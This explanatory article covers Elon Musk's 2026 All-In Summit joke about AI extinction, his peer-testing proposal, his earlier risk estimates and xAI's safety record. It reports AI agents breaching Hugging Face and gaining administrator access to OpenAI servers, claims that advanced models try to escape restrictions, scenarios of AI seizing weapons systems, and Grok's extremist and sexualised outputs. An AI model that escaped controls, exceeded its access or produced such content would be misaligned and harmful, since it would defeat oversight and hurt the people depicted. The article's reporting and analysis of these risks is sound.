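# Elon Musk's joke about AI extinction at the All-In Summit 2026, and his call for rival companies to test each other's models

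## What Musk was asked and what he answered

In September 2026, a host at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, asked Elon Musk whether artificial intelligence (AI) would kill everyone within ten years. Musk joked that he did not want to disappoint anybody, but that we all die one day anyway. He also warned that the dangers of AI had become serious and would grow as the models improved unless companies did more about safety. He urged the leading AI companies to test each other's models before releasing them. *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması* (Topçu, 2026) gives the fullest account of the joke, taken from Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency.

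The host asked about extinction risk over the next ten years, meaning the probability that AI causes the death of all humans in that time. Musk's joke did not specify a time span. A figure for extinction risk means little without one, because a 10% chance within ten years is a very different claim from a 10% chance within a thousand years.

Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He also founded xAI, which makes the Grok models and competes with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In early 2026 xAI and SpaceX merged in a $250 billion deal, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s Merger, Palantir’s Impressive Revenue Growth, New Disney CEO* (2026). Some later reports therefore refer to xAI as SpaceXAI or just SpaceX. SpaceX went public on 12 June, as Fortune (2026) reported.

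The summit ran from 13 to 15 September, according to *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The summit's organisers are the hosts of the All-In podcast, the technology investors Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Musk joined a session with Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president.

The session followed several days of public warnings from people at the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for a slowdown, a deliberate and coordinated reduction in how fast companies improve frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). His plan also provides for embedded evaluators, outside testers who would work inside an AI company with offices, badges and laptops like those of its employees (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Musk reposted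 the essay on X with the comment "Dario is right", which the hosts asked him about during the session.

### The conversation in order

A long Chinese transcript by 李, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, covers most of the talk but is marked as abridged. It labels every questioner "host", so readers can't tell which host asked what. According to timings that a forum user posted with a link to the video, SmokingJoe (2026), in *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review*, Shotwell speaks without Musk for the first 27 minutes. Musk joins at 27:37, reaches his testing proposal by 29:55, and is talking about SpaceX's Starship rocket at 45:10, so the part about AI lasted less than 18 minutes.

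A host first asked what had happened in the past 72 hours. Musk said that it had been quite a week and that it was now obvious AI could be very dangerous. He told the audience to look up an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had attacked the platform for a week. Musk said the agents had also gained administrator access to OpenAI's servers, and that OpenAI had taken a week to notice.

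He drew a general claim from this, but accounts differ on how strong it was. 李 reports him saying that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions, while Topçu reports him arguing that sufficiently advanced models can escape them. The difference matters for safety, but it is unclear which he meant without his original English words.

In the same answer, Musk proposed that companies test rivals' models for dangers before release. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "instead of grading your own homework", a company would have competitors grading it and raising the alarm. The article lists the participants he had in mind as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. Musk and much of the press also call the idea peer review. A developer would give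 rivals access to its API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without seeing its internal workings, and the rivals would run their own safety tests through it. Musk said Congress might eventually want to create a regulator, but companies could start testing each other's models at once.

Huamani notes that Musk had already suggested, in an interview with the *Economist* that summer, giving competitors a week or two to review each new model. At the summit he also called for an agreement with China. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) treated this proposal as the main news because President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping were to meet the following week.

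One host objected that companies might use the tests to steal from each other. Musk replied that the testing tools would log everything, so it would be easy to spot anyone attempting distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities). A host then asked why developers had not built in ways to observe what their models do from the start, and whether they had moved too fast. Musk returned to his homework comparison and said that people who grade their own work always miss something. He did not answer the question about speed.

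A host then asked whether Musk, in saying "Dario is right", had meant Amodei's description of the danger or his regulatory remedy. Musk said he had meant the danger. He added that he had perhaps said more than he should have, and that his later clarification on X had drawn much less attention. He said AI was now very dangerous and companies had to do better on safety, or the risk might grow exponentially as models developed. He gave no rate of growth or starting figure, so "exponentially" is best taken as "very fast". He said many people at Anthropic and OpenAI were also describing their own models as very dangerous, and he thought the public should believe them. According to 东方财富网, he said Anthropic had on the whole put more care into safety than OpenAI, though even Anthropic admitted to being worried about its own models.

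This explanation narrows what Musk had endorsed. Two days after the talk, Huamani listed him among the backers of a slowdown and quoted the same three-word post. On stage, Musk agreed with Amodei's diagnosis and supported mutual testing, but he did not make clear whether he wanted anyone to build models more slowly.

A host then said that cyberattacks were clearly a risk, but that several steps lie between an AI that can hack and the death of all humans, and asked how one would lead to the other. Musk answered that it would be very bad if AI gained control of military systems and launched a weapon. The host objected that those systems aren't connected to the internet. Musk replied that people say so, but he suspected the systems still get a software update now and then. The host conceded that this was hard to rule out.

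### The joke and its wording

Neither the ten-year question nor the joke is in 李's transcript. Anadolu gives the question in Turkish as "Hepimiz 10 yıl içinde ölecek miyiz?", or "Are we all going to die within 10 years?" It gives Musk's reply as "Sizi hayal kırıklığına uğratmak istemem ama günün birinde zaten hepimiz öleceğiz", which is roughly "I don't want to disappoint you, but one day we will all die anyway." Musk was speaking English, so this version has been translated into Turkish and back and can't be relied on for his exact words. He may well have said something closer to "I hate to break it to you", which would read much the same in Turkish.

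The same Turkish sentence is in Haberler's *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceği" iddialarına esprili yanıt* (2026), and TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) credits its story to Anadolu. Agreement among these outlets adds little evidence, because they were passing on one agency's text. Comparing Anadolu with 李 where the two overlap is a better check. In both, Musk answers a question about how AI could threaten humanity by saying that it would be bad if AI took over military systems, and he warns that risks will rise with better models unless safety improves. Anadolu's example is an order to launch a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese text mentions only some kind of weapon. The agency's account holds up well on these points, which is some reason to trust it on the joke too.

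The timing of the joke is less clear. Topçu's Turkish account puts it first, followed by the warning, the military remark and the testing proposal. But news stories usually lead with the most striking line, and in the transcript the testing proposal comes well before the military remark, so Topçu's order is not evidence of the order on stage. Musk may have made the joke near the start, after the question about the past 72 hours, or, at least as plausibly, just before the military exchange, when the host was already talking about the death of all humans.

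### Date, place and a disputed remark

Musk spoke on Monday, 14 September, Los Angeles time, though Chinese reports date the talk to the 15th. International Business Times reported that he spoke on Monday, and SmokingJoe posted the link to the video at 11:06 that night, Pacific time. TRT Haber published Anadolu's story at 12:34 p.m. on the 15th in Turkey, which was 2:34 a.m. in Los Angeles, and Haberler followed nine minutes later. Both were too early to be covering a daytime session on the 15th. The Chinese date probably comes from the time difference, because Beijing is 15 hours ahead of Los Angeles in September and anything after 9 a.m. on Monday in California falls on Tuesday in China.

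Musk took part remotely by video, 东方财富网 reported, while Shotwell was on stage. Phrases such as "at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles" give the wrong impression that he was there in person. In 李's transcript, a host remarks that Musk is in Memphis, where he was helping to install GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Musk also shows off the "palace" he lives in there, an Airstream trailer.

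The remaining disagreement is about who said what. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), published by 澎湃新闻, the Shanghai outlet known in English as The Paper, reports that Musk mocked the AI companies for giving a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they would like. He compared this to a crazy game of four-dimensional chess. The article's headline is based on this remark, which was fairly clearly aimed at Anthropic, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

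In 李's transcript, a host makes the remark about the 10% and the shares. Musk has just said that the public should believe the people at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the host follows the remark by asking how a cyberattack could kill everyone. This version is more convincing because the remark leads into a question, and the hosts were the ones asking questions. 澎湃新闻 prints the sentence about believing the companies' staff and the line about shares as one quotation, which is what would result if a reporter merged two speakers' words. The transcript is a shortened translation and could have mislabeled the speaker, but on this evidence the line belongs to a host. If Musk said it, he was accusing his rivals of hypocrisy three months after his own company, which included xAI, had sold shares to the public.

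### Why the joke does not answer the question

The host asked whether everyone will be dead within ten years, and Musk replied that everyone dies eventually. That would be true whether AI were harmless or certain to kill everyone next year, so his reply doesn't help anyone tell which is the case. Individual deaths are spread over a century or so, and new people are always being born, which is how humanity has survived the deaths of all its past members.

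Some arithmetic shows the size of the gap. United Nations estimates put the world's population at about 8.3 billion, with somewhat more than 60 million deaths a year. The number of deaths is rising as the population grows and ages, so 65 million a year is a fair round average for the coming decade. Ten years of that makes 650 million deaths. Divided by 8.3 billion, this comes to 7.8%. About 8% of humanity, then, will die within ten years even if AI harms nobody. (The true share of people alive today is a little lower, because some of those deaths will be of children not yet born.)

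Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend), said that he personally put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade above 10%, 澎湃新闻 reported. At 10%, the expected deaths over the same ten years would be 830 million, which is the 8.3 billion people who would die multiplied by the probability that it happens. That is more than all the ordinary deaths of the decade.

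| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected deaths from extinction | An average person's chance of dying within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8% |
| 1% | 83 million | 9% |
| 10% | 830 million | 17% |
| 20% | 1.66 billion | 26% |

The last column combines both risks. The average person has about a 92% chance of surviving ordinary causes of death over the next ten years and, in the third row, a 90% chance of escaping extinction. Multiplying the two gives an 83% chance of surviving both and a 17% chance of dying. On these assumptions, a 10% extinction risk roughly doubles the average person's chance of being dead by 2036.

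Timing makes a small difference. If the catastrophe came only at the end of the decade, 650 million of the people alive today would have died of other causes by then, and the expected toll among the rest would be about 765 million, which is still higher. That figure leaves out everyone born in the meantime, well over a billion people at current birth rates.

The effect of this risk varies widely with age, which an average doesn't show. Most ninety-year-olds will die within ten years anyway, so the extra risk changes little for them, and Musk's joke is close to a fair reply. A thirty-year-old in a rich country has perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of dying in the next ten years, and an added 10% extinction risk would raise that to 11% or 12%.

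Even the expected deaths understate the difference. The 650 million ordinary deaths are close to certain, but the population still grows, because births outnumber deaths by about two to one. A 10% extinction risk is a 10% chance that everyone dies and no later generations are born. The two totals will seem roughly comparable to someone who cares only about people now alive, but not to someone who also cares whether humanity continues.

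None of this shows that the chance is 10%. Hubinger's figure is one researcher's judgement, and there are no past extinctions from AI to check it against. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected deaths would be 8.3 million, about as many as now occur in seven weeks. Whether 0.1% is a better estimate depends on facts about AI, and human mortality has no bearing on it.

### Deflection or dark humour

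It is fair to call the joke a deflection, because the host asked a yes-or-no question that included a date, and Musk did not answer yes or no or give a date. When the hosts asked for a mechanism, he said it would be bad if AI controlled weapons, but did not say how likely that was. In 2024 he did give a number, putting the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2024), though he set no time limit and did not define going bad as extinction.

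The joke can just as fairly be heard as dark humour from someone giving a serious warning. In the same few minutes, Musk called AI very dangerous, told the audience to believe the companies' own staff, and asked for a safeguard that could start immediately. Topçu describes his tone as mocking but, in the sentence that introduces the joke, also reports his warning that the dangers have reached a serious level. Anyone who saw only the headline, which says that one day we will all die, missed that warning.

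The two readings are compatible, because Musk left the ten-year question unanswered but treated the danger as real. What he meant by the joke is harder to judge, partly because it is unclear when in the conversation he made it. If he made it before his warnings, they look like his real answer, but if he made it after them, it was more of an aside. A host could have cleared this up by asking him for a probability within ten years, but nobody does in 李's transcript. After the exchange about software updates for weapons, the hosts ask Shotwell for her assessment of Musk.

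## What Musk had said about AI and human extinction before the summit

Musk publicly put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% to 20% at least three times between March 2024 and March 2025. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the figure on American television five days before the summit talk. Musk had been warning about AI long before he gave that estimate. In 2023 he asked companies to pause, but by July 2026 he thought that nobody could stop AI and that perhaps nobody should.

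### From the "demon" remark to the pause letter

In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. His best-known warning came on 24 October, when an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference asked him about AI. He guessed that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. In a longer version of the answer published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies such threats, Musk said "we're summoning the demon" and compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. An existential threat usually means a danger to humanity's survival or its long-term future,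 so the remark covers more than extinction.

A few weeks later, Musk wrote in a comment on the essay site Edge.org that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or ten at most. He added that the leading AI companies believed they could keep bad superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) from escaping onto the internet. The comment soon disappeared from the site, but a forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserved the text, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quoted it. The ten years ended in November 2024. Musk never defined "seriously dangerous", so it is hard to say whether he was wrong. If he meant a threat to everyone's life, that had not happened by then.

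Musk responded by helping to start an AI developer. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email among messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI's announcement of 11 December 2015, reproduced in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, described it as a non-profit that would try to benefit "humanity as a whole". Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* named Musk and Altman as its co-chairs. Musk left OpenAI in 2018.

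The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the pause letter in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, though work on existing systems could continue. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" (Stein-Perlman, 2023, *FLI open letter*). They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, and outsiders to be able to verify the pause, but did not explain how this would be done (Fortune, 2023).

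Musk signed the letter but did not claim to have written it, so it is weaker evidence of his views than his own speeches. He launched xAI later in 2023. In 2026 he played down his part in the letter, describing himself as one of about 500 signatories, though Fortune counted more than 1,100 when it came out.

### The 10% to 20% estimates

In March 2024 Musk took part in a "Great AI Debate" at the Abundance Summit, a business conference. He said there was some chance that AI "will end humanity", and that he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20% "or something like that". He thought a good outcome was more likely. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*, drawing on Business Insider, noted that he did not explain how he arrived at the figure. His wording suggests that he took it at least partly from Hinton.

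He gave the same range in Riyadh that October, this time for the chance that AI "goes bad". He also called AI "a significant existential threat" there (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). He predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and would match all humans combined about three years after that.

Musk gave the estimate closest to the summit host's question in March 2025, as a guest on Cruz's podcast, recorded at the White House. An interviewer asked how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* reports his reply as 20% likely, or maybe 10%, in five to ten years. The transcript in The Singju Post (2025) is garbled here, with only "Likely, maybe 10%" and "Actually 10 years". The Spectator's version is better because, in the transcript,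 Musk immediately adds that the glass was 80% to 90% full, which leaves 10% to 20%. The transcript also shows that the interviewer asked for a time frame and Musk gave one.

Musk described the full part of the glass as "extreme prosperity for all". Annihilation and extreme prosperity then add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for anything in between, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, or a world much like the present one with better software. A forecaster who had worked through the possibilities would have given these outcomes some probability.

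Musk joked about the subject on 9 July 2025, while presenting xAI's Grok 4 model. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, also quotes him calling the speed of progress "a little terrifying". As at the summit, he joked and expressed worry in the same appearance, but the Grok 4 remark was about his own attitude and he gave no number with it.

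### The OpenAI trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable mission. On 28 April 2026, his first day on the witness stand in Oakland, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026; Washington Examiner, *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony*, 2026). He said he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. He also said OpenAI originated in a 2015 meeting at which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

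He also testified that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027, and that he had "extreme concerns" about it, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). "Could kill us all" expresses only a possibility, so someone could honestly say it whether they put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two.

Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Musk's expert witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, from giving his opinion on how likely human extinction was. On 30 April Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked to show a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe, arguing that she had ruled out only numerical estimates. She then barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe at all, because the case was about breach of charitable trust. According to the Mendocino Voice (2026), when Molo insisted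 that the risk was real, she answered, "I believe that you believe that," and added that it was ironic that his client was developing the same technology.

The line "we all could die as a result of artificial intelligence", which TechRadar used in the headline of *This is a real risk, we all could die*, comes from this argument between the judge and Molo, not from Musk's testimony. The jury was out of the room at the time, but it had heard Musk's own warning two days earlier.

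On 18 May the nine jurors found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was advisory and that the judge accepted its finding the same day. According to Fortune (2026), the time limit was three years, and the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict is therefore not evidence about how dangerous AI is, or about whether Musk had been right to distrust OpenAI with it.

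### The July 2026 interview

Musk's longest statement on the subject before the summit came in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of the *Economist*, published on 23 July. The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) is available as a machine-made transcript with some errors, and *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) has a cleaner version of the main passages. Most later coverage, such as Fortune (2026), focused on his idea that rival companies should review each other's models.

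Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. "I think it is unlikely," he said, meaning that humans were unlikely to be in control. He went on to say that the gap in intelligence between AI and humans would be far larger than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that it was hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, around 2031. In Riyadh he had forecast much the same thing for 2028 or 2029.

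Humans could lose control to AI without going extinct, just as chimpanzees still exist without running the world. In the same interview, Musk called an age of "amazing abundance" the most likely result and said he hoped AI would have good values and care about people. He thought the most important thing for safety was for AI to be curious and seek the truth as far as possible.

Musk's own estimate of the risk suggests that he was relying heavily on those values. Suppose he still held his 2025 view that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing extinction within ten years, and that it can do so only after humans have lost control. If loss of control in that time is certain, the chance that AI in charge would kill everyone is also 10% to 20%. If loss of control is only 50% likely, that chance doubles to 20% to 40%. Either way, he would be expecting an AI in charge to leave humans alive in most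 cases. His reason was that a truth-seeking AI would foster humanity, but he gave no evidence for this.

It is doubtful, though, that he still held that estimate. Minton Beddoes brought up the 10% to 20% figure herself and asked whether he had changed his mind. He answered that the risk was "not zero". When she asked again, he said, "in the long run, we're all dead, of course", and talked about the universe cooling until nothing is left. She pointed out that ten years was not very far off, and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up. "Yes," he said, "but let's say you can't do anything about it." His "yes" may mean he would board it, or only that he was acknowledging her point.

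In the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*, the interviewer states the 10% to 20% chance, and Musk neither repeats nor withdraws it. The text above the transcript nevertheless lists it among the things he "still sees". IBTimes UK's *Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years* (2026) also reported that he had maintained the figure.

Musk's answer about the long run is close to the joke he made at the summit seven weeks later. Both times he was asked about a period of about ten years and replied that everyone dies eventually. The repetition makes it more likely that the summit joke was a reply he had ready, rather than a slip or a flash of nerves. The phrase about the long run comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who used it in 1923 to make nearly the opposite point. Keynes was criticising economists who dismissed present trouble because things would settle down in the long run.

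### Cruz's account in September

On 9 September Cruz said on the talk show *The View* that Musk had told him AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. The hosts had asked what Congress would do after a former Anthropic researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) placed the conversation "back in January", but Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* correctly traced it to the March 2025 podcast, which premiered on 17 March according to The Singju Post.

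Cruz was therefore passing on an estimate that was almost eighteen months old. Musk had said five to ten years in March 2025, which meant 2030 to 2035, and by September 2026 the start of that period was only three and a half years away. Anyone who thought the estimate was new would have placed the danger a year and a half later than Musk had.

### What the number covers

The statements differ in what they predict, and only a few of them have a date.

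| Date | Occasion | Outcome | Chance | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | MIT conference | Existential threat | None given | None |
| November 2014 | Edge.org comment | Something "seriously dangerous" | None given | Five years, ten at most |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Profound risks to humanity | None given | None |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | End of humanity | 10–20% | None |
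| October 2024 | Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | None |
| March 2025 | Cruz podcast | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 10–20% | Five to ten years |
| April 2026 | OpenAI trial | AI kills everyone | "Could" | None |
| July 2026 | *Economist* interview | Humans lose control | More likely than not | Ten years |
| July 2026 | *Economist* interview | Harm from AI and robots | "Not zero" | None |

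Musk did not give a method for any of these. The three numerical estimates should also differ if he meant them literally. AI could go bad in many ways without killing everyone, so "goes bad" should get a higher number than the end of humanity. Killer robots are only one way AI might cause extinction (an engineered disease is another), so they should get a lower one. A five-to-ten-year limit should lower the last figure further. Musk gave the same range all three times, within about a year. He most likely uses 10% to 20% to mean that disaster is improbable but far too likely to ignore, however the risk is worded. That is an honest enough use of a number, but the range is too imprecise for much calculation.

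Leaving out the time span makes the biggest difference. If the chance of extinction at some point in the future is 20%, the chance within ten years could be anything from zero to 20%. A 20% chance within ten years means the total risk is at least 20%, since more danger may follow in later decades. If the risk stayed at 20% per decade, humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving one decade, 64% of surviving two, and about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power) of surviving a century.

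| Estimate, with equal risk in every decade | Within ten years | Within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% within ten years | 20% | 89% |
| 10% within ten years | 10% | 65% |
| 20% within a century | 2% | 20% |
| 10% within a century | 1% | 10% |

In the coming decade the third row means about 180 million expected deaths from extinction, roughly a ninth of the toll in the first.

The assumption that the risk is equal in every decade doesn't fit Musk's forecasts very well. If AI overtakes all of humanity around 2031, most of the danger may come in the years just before and after, and people who survive them may be fairly safe. An undated 20% risk and a 20% risk within ten years could then be almost the same estimate. Musk may well have thought so in 2024, but he did not say it, and his forecasts of when AI will overtake people have changed too much for us to infer it from them.

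### From a pause to "enjoy the ride"

Musk has believed since 2014 that AI might destroy humanity. Throughout that time he has been willing to build it anyway, first as a counterweight to Google and later as a competitor to OpenAI. Since at least 2024, he has also said that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one.

Musk's view of stopping AI has changed. In 2023 he signed a request for companies to stop for six months and for governments to force them to if necessary. In July 2026 he told Minton Beddoes that he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and that his philosophy was now "Let's enjoy the ride". He said he sometimes thought that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all.

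These are separate claims. Musk supported the first, that nobody can stop AI, with his own history. He said he had helped create OpenAI to balance Google, some of its staff had left to found Anthropic, and Anthropic now led the field, so he had unintentionally sped AI up. This shows that founding another AI company is a poor way to slow AI down, but it is little evidence about whether governments could. Elsewhere in the interview he named chips and electricity as the limits on AI, and said that American export controls had left China short of chips. Governments can restrict both chips and electricity. He also wanted the American and Chinese governments to have the power to hold back a dangerous model, so he presumably meant that they could delay particular models but not the general advance of AI.

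The second claim, that people shouldn't stop AI even if they could, does not follow from abundance being the most likely outcome. A pause would delay abundance but not necessarily prevent it, and the delay might be worthwhile if researchers used it to lower the risk. But a long delay would also lead to deaths that better medicine might have prevented. Musk did not weigh these benefits and harms against each other, and he hedged the remark with "perhaps" and "probably".

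The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", since he sells both AI models and robots. That is a reason to check his argument, though it doesn't refute it. The pause would have suited him too. In March 2023 OpenAI was ahead and he had no model on the market, so six months without new training runs would have set his rivals back far more than him. He was still uneasy about the danger, and told Minton Beddoes that he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a day.

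## How Musk's own company has handled safety

Since 2023, xAI has built increasingly capable models while Musk has continued to warn about AI. He argues that somebody will build such models anyway, and that an AI made to seek the truth will probably treat people well. xAI has published a framework for managing the dangers. Its chatbot, Grok, has had some of the worst public failures of any leading model, and former employees say the company has almost no safety staff.

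### Why he builds what he fears

In August 2026, just after SpaceX bought the programming-tool maker Cursor for $60 billion, Musk told Cursor's staff that AI models would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control. He said SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build them before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, said these remarks, reported by The Information, made no sense. He asked why it matters who builds the technology first if nobody will be able to control it.

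There is an answer, though Musk does not seem to have given it that day. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes at length from an interview earlier in the year. Musk accepted there too that humans would lose control, but said that an AI's makers could give it the right values, or at least "try to have the right values". If control is bound to fail, people would have to rely on the AI's values to protect them, and the company that built such an AI first would choose those values.

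That argument is coherent, but it depends on a lot being true. The developer has to know how to instil the values, and they have to survive as the system grows and helps to build its successors. xAI also has to do this better than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would, or there is no reason to prefer that it wins. Landymore points out that Musk did not claim this to the Cursor staff.

The value Musk relies on most is truth-seeking. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and he told Patel that an AI with this aim would be curious about where humanity was going and would find people more interesting than rocks. thezvi replies that the easiest way to know where humanity will go is to make sure it goes nowhere. He adds that rocks are the wrong comparison because a powerful AI would weigh humans against everything else it could do with the same energy. He is right about the argument as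 Musk stated it. Biologists are curious about mice but still kill them in experiments, and an AI could hold accurate beliefs about people without wanting to keep them alive. Musk also said he would tell Grok to care about expanding human consciousness, a separate instruction that would hardly be needed if curiosity were enough.

In practice, truth-seeking has partly meant fewer restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok 3 came with an "Unhinged Mode" for offensive answers in February 2025. That month, users also found that Grok's system prompt (the instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation) told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that Musk had not been involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He was glad xAI let users see its prompts, and with good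 reason, since that was how they found the instruction.

### The risk framework

xAI (2025) published a first draft of its risk framework in February 2025. It covered only future models not yet in development, and xAI planned to update it within three months. The August version, by xAI (2025), came out after six. In between, the company released Grok 4 without any safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. xAI published a short safety document for the model in August.

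The version of 30 December 2025, again by xAI (2025), set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI wrote with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

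The biology limit is fairly strict, but a model could lie in 49% of the honesty test's cases and still pass. The test is designed to provoke lies, so this does not mean that Grok could lie half the time in ordinary use. The limit is still strange for a company that expects truthfulness to keep people safe.

xAI (2026) replaced this version with one that took effect on 30 June 2026. It covers four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model; and large-scale manipulation. The numerical limits are gone. xAI now promises to develop or release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", with a safety margin, but does not publish what counts as acceptable or name the person or body that decides.

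If a model falls short, xAI may limit some features to trusted users, add controls for certain kinds of customer, or reassess the risks. If it discovers a serious incident after release, it may cut off the accounts involved or temporarily shut the system down. Almost all of these steps are optional, and the company's firmest commitment is to report incidents to authorities where the law requires it.

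The four dangers come from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only that chapter, in the summer of 2025, and declined to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. It must still follow the Act's rules on those two subjects, but has to show compliance in another way.

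Other changes between December and June are relevant to Musk's testing proposal. In December xAI wrote that it worked with governments, private testing firms, academics and "industry peers" to find the points at which safeguards could best stop an attacker. In June it wrote only that "xAI works to identify" them. It also dropped a section on outside review and a promise that employees who reported breaches of the framework would be protected from retaliation. In December xAI relied on outside assessments that rated its models below a human professional in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In June it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

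### Grok's failures

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. It said a change to code outside the underlying model had been live for about 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

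If xAI's explanation is right, a small change to the code surrounding Grok was enough to make it praise Hitler in public, though nobody intended that. This bears directly on Musk's plan to give AI good values. On 19 September, the European Commission asked X, which xAI owned by then, about the posts, according to a press release that IT-Online reprinted.

The sexualised images were a different sort of failure. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users doing this to children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, based on work by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The German broadcaster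 DW gives three million images in under two weeks, tens of thousands of which appeared to show children. The daily rates are closer than the totals, at 200,000 or more in both cases.

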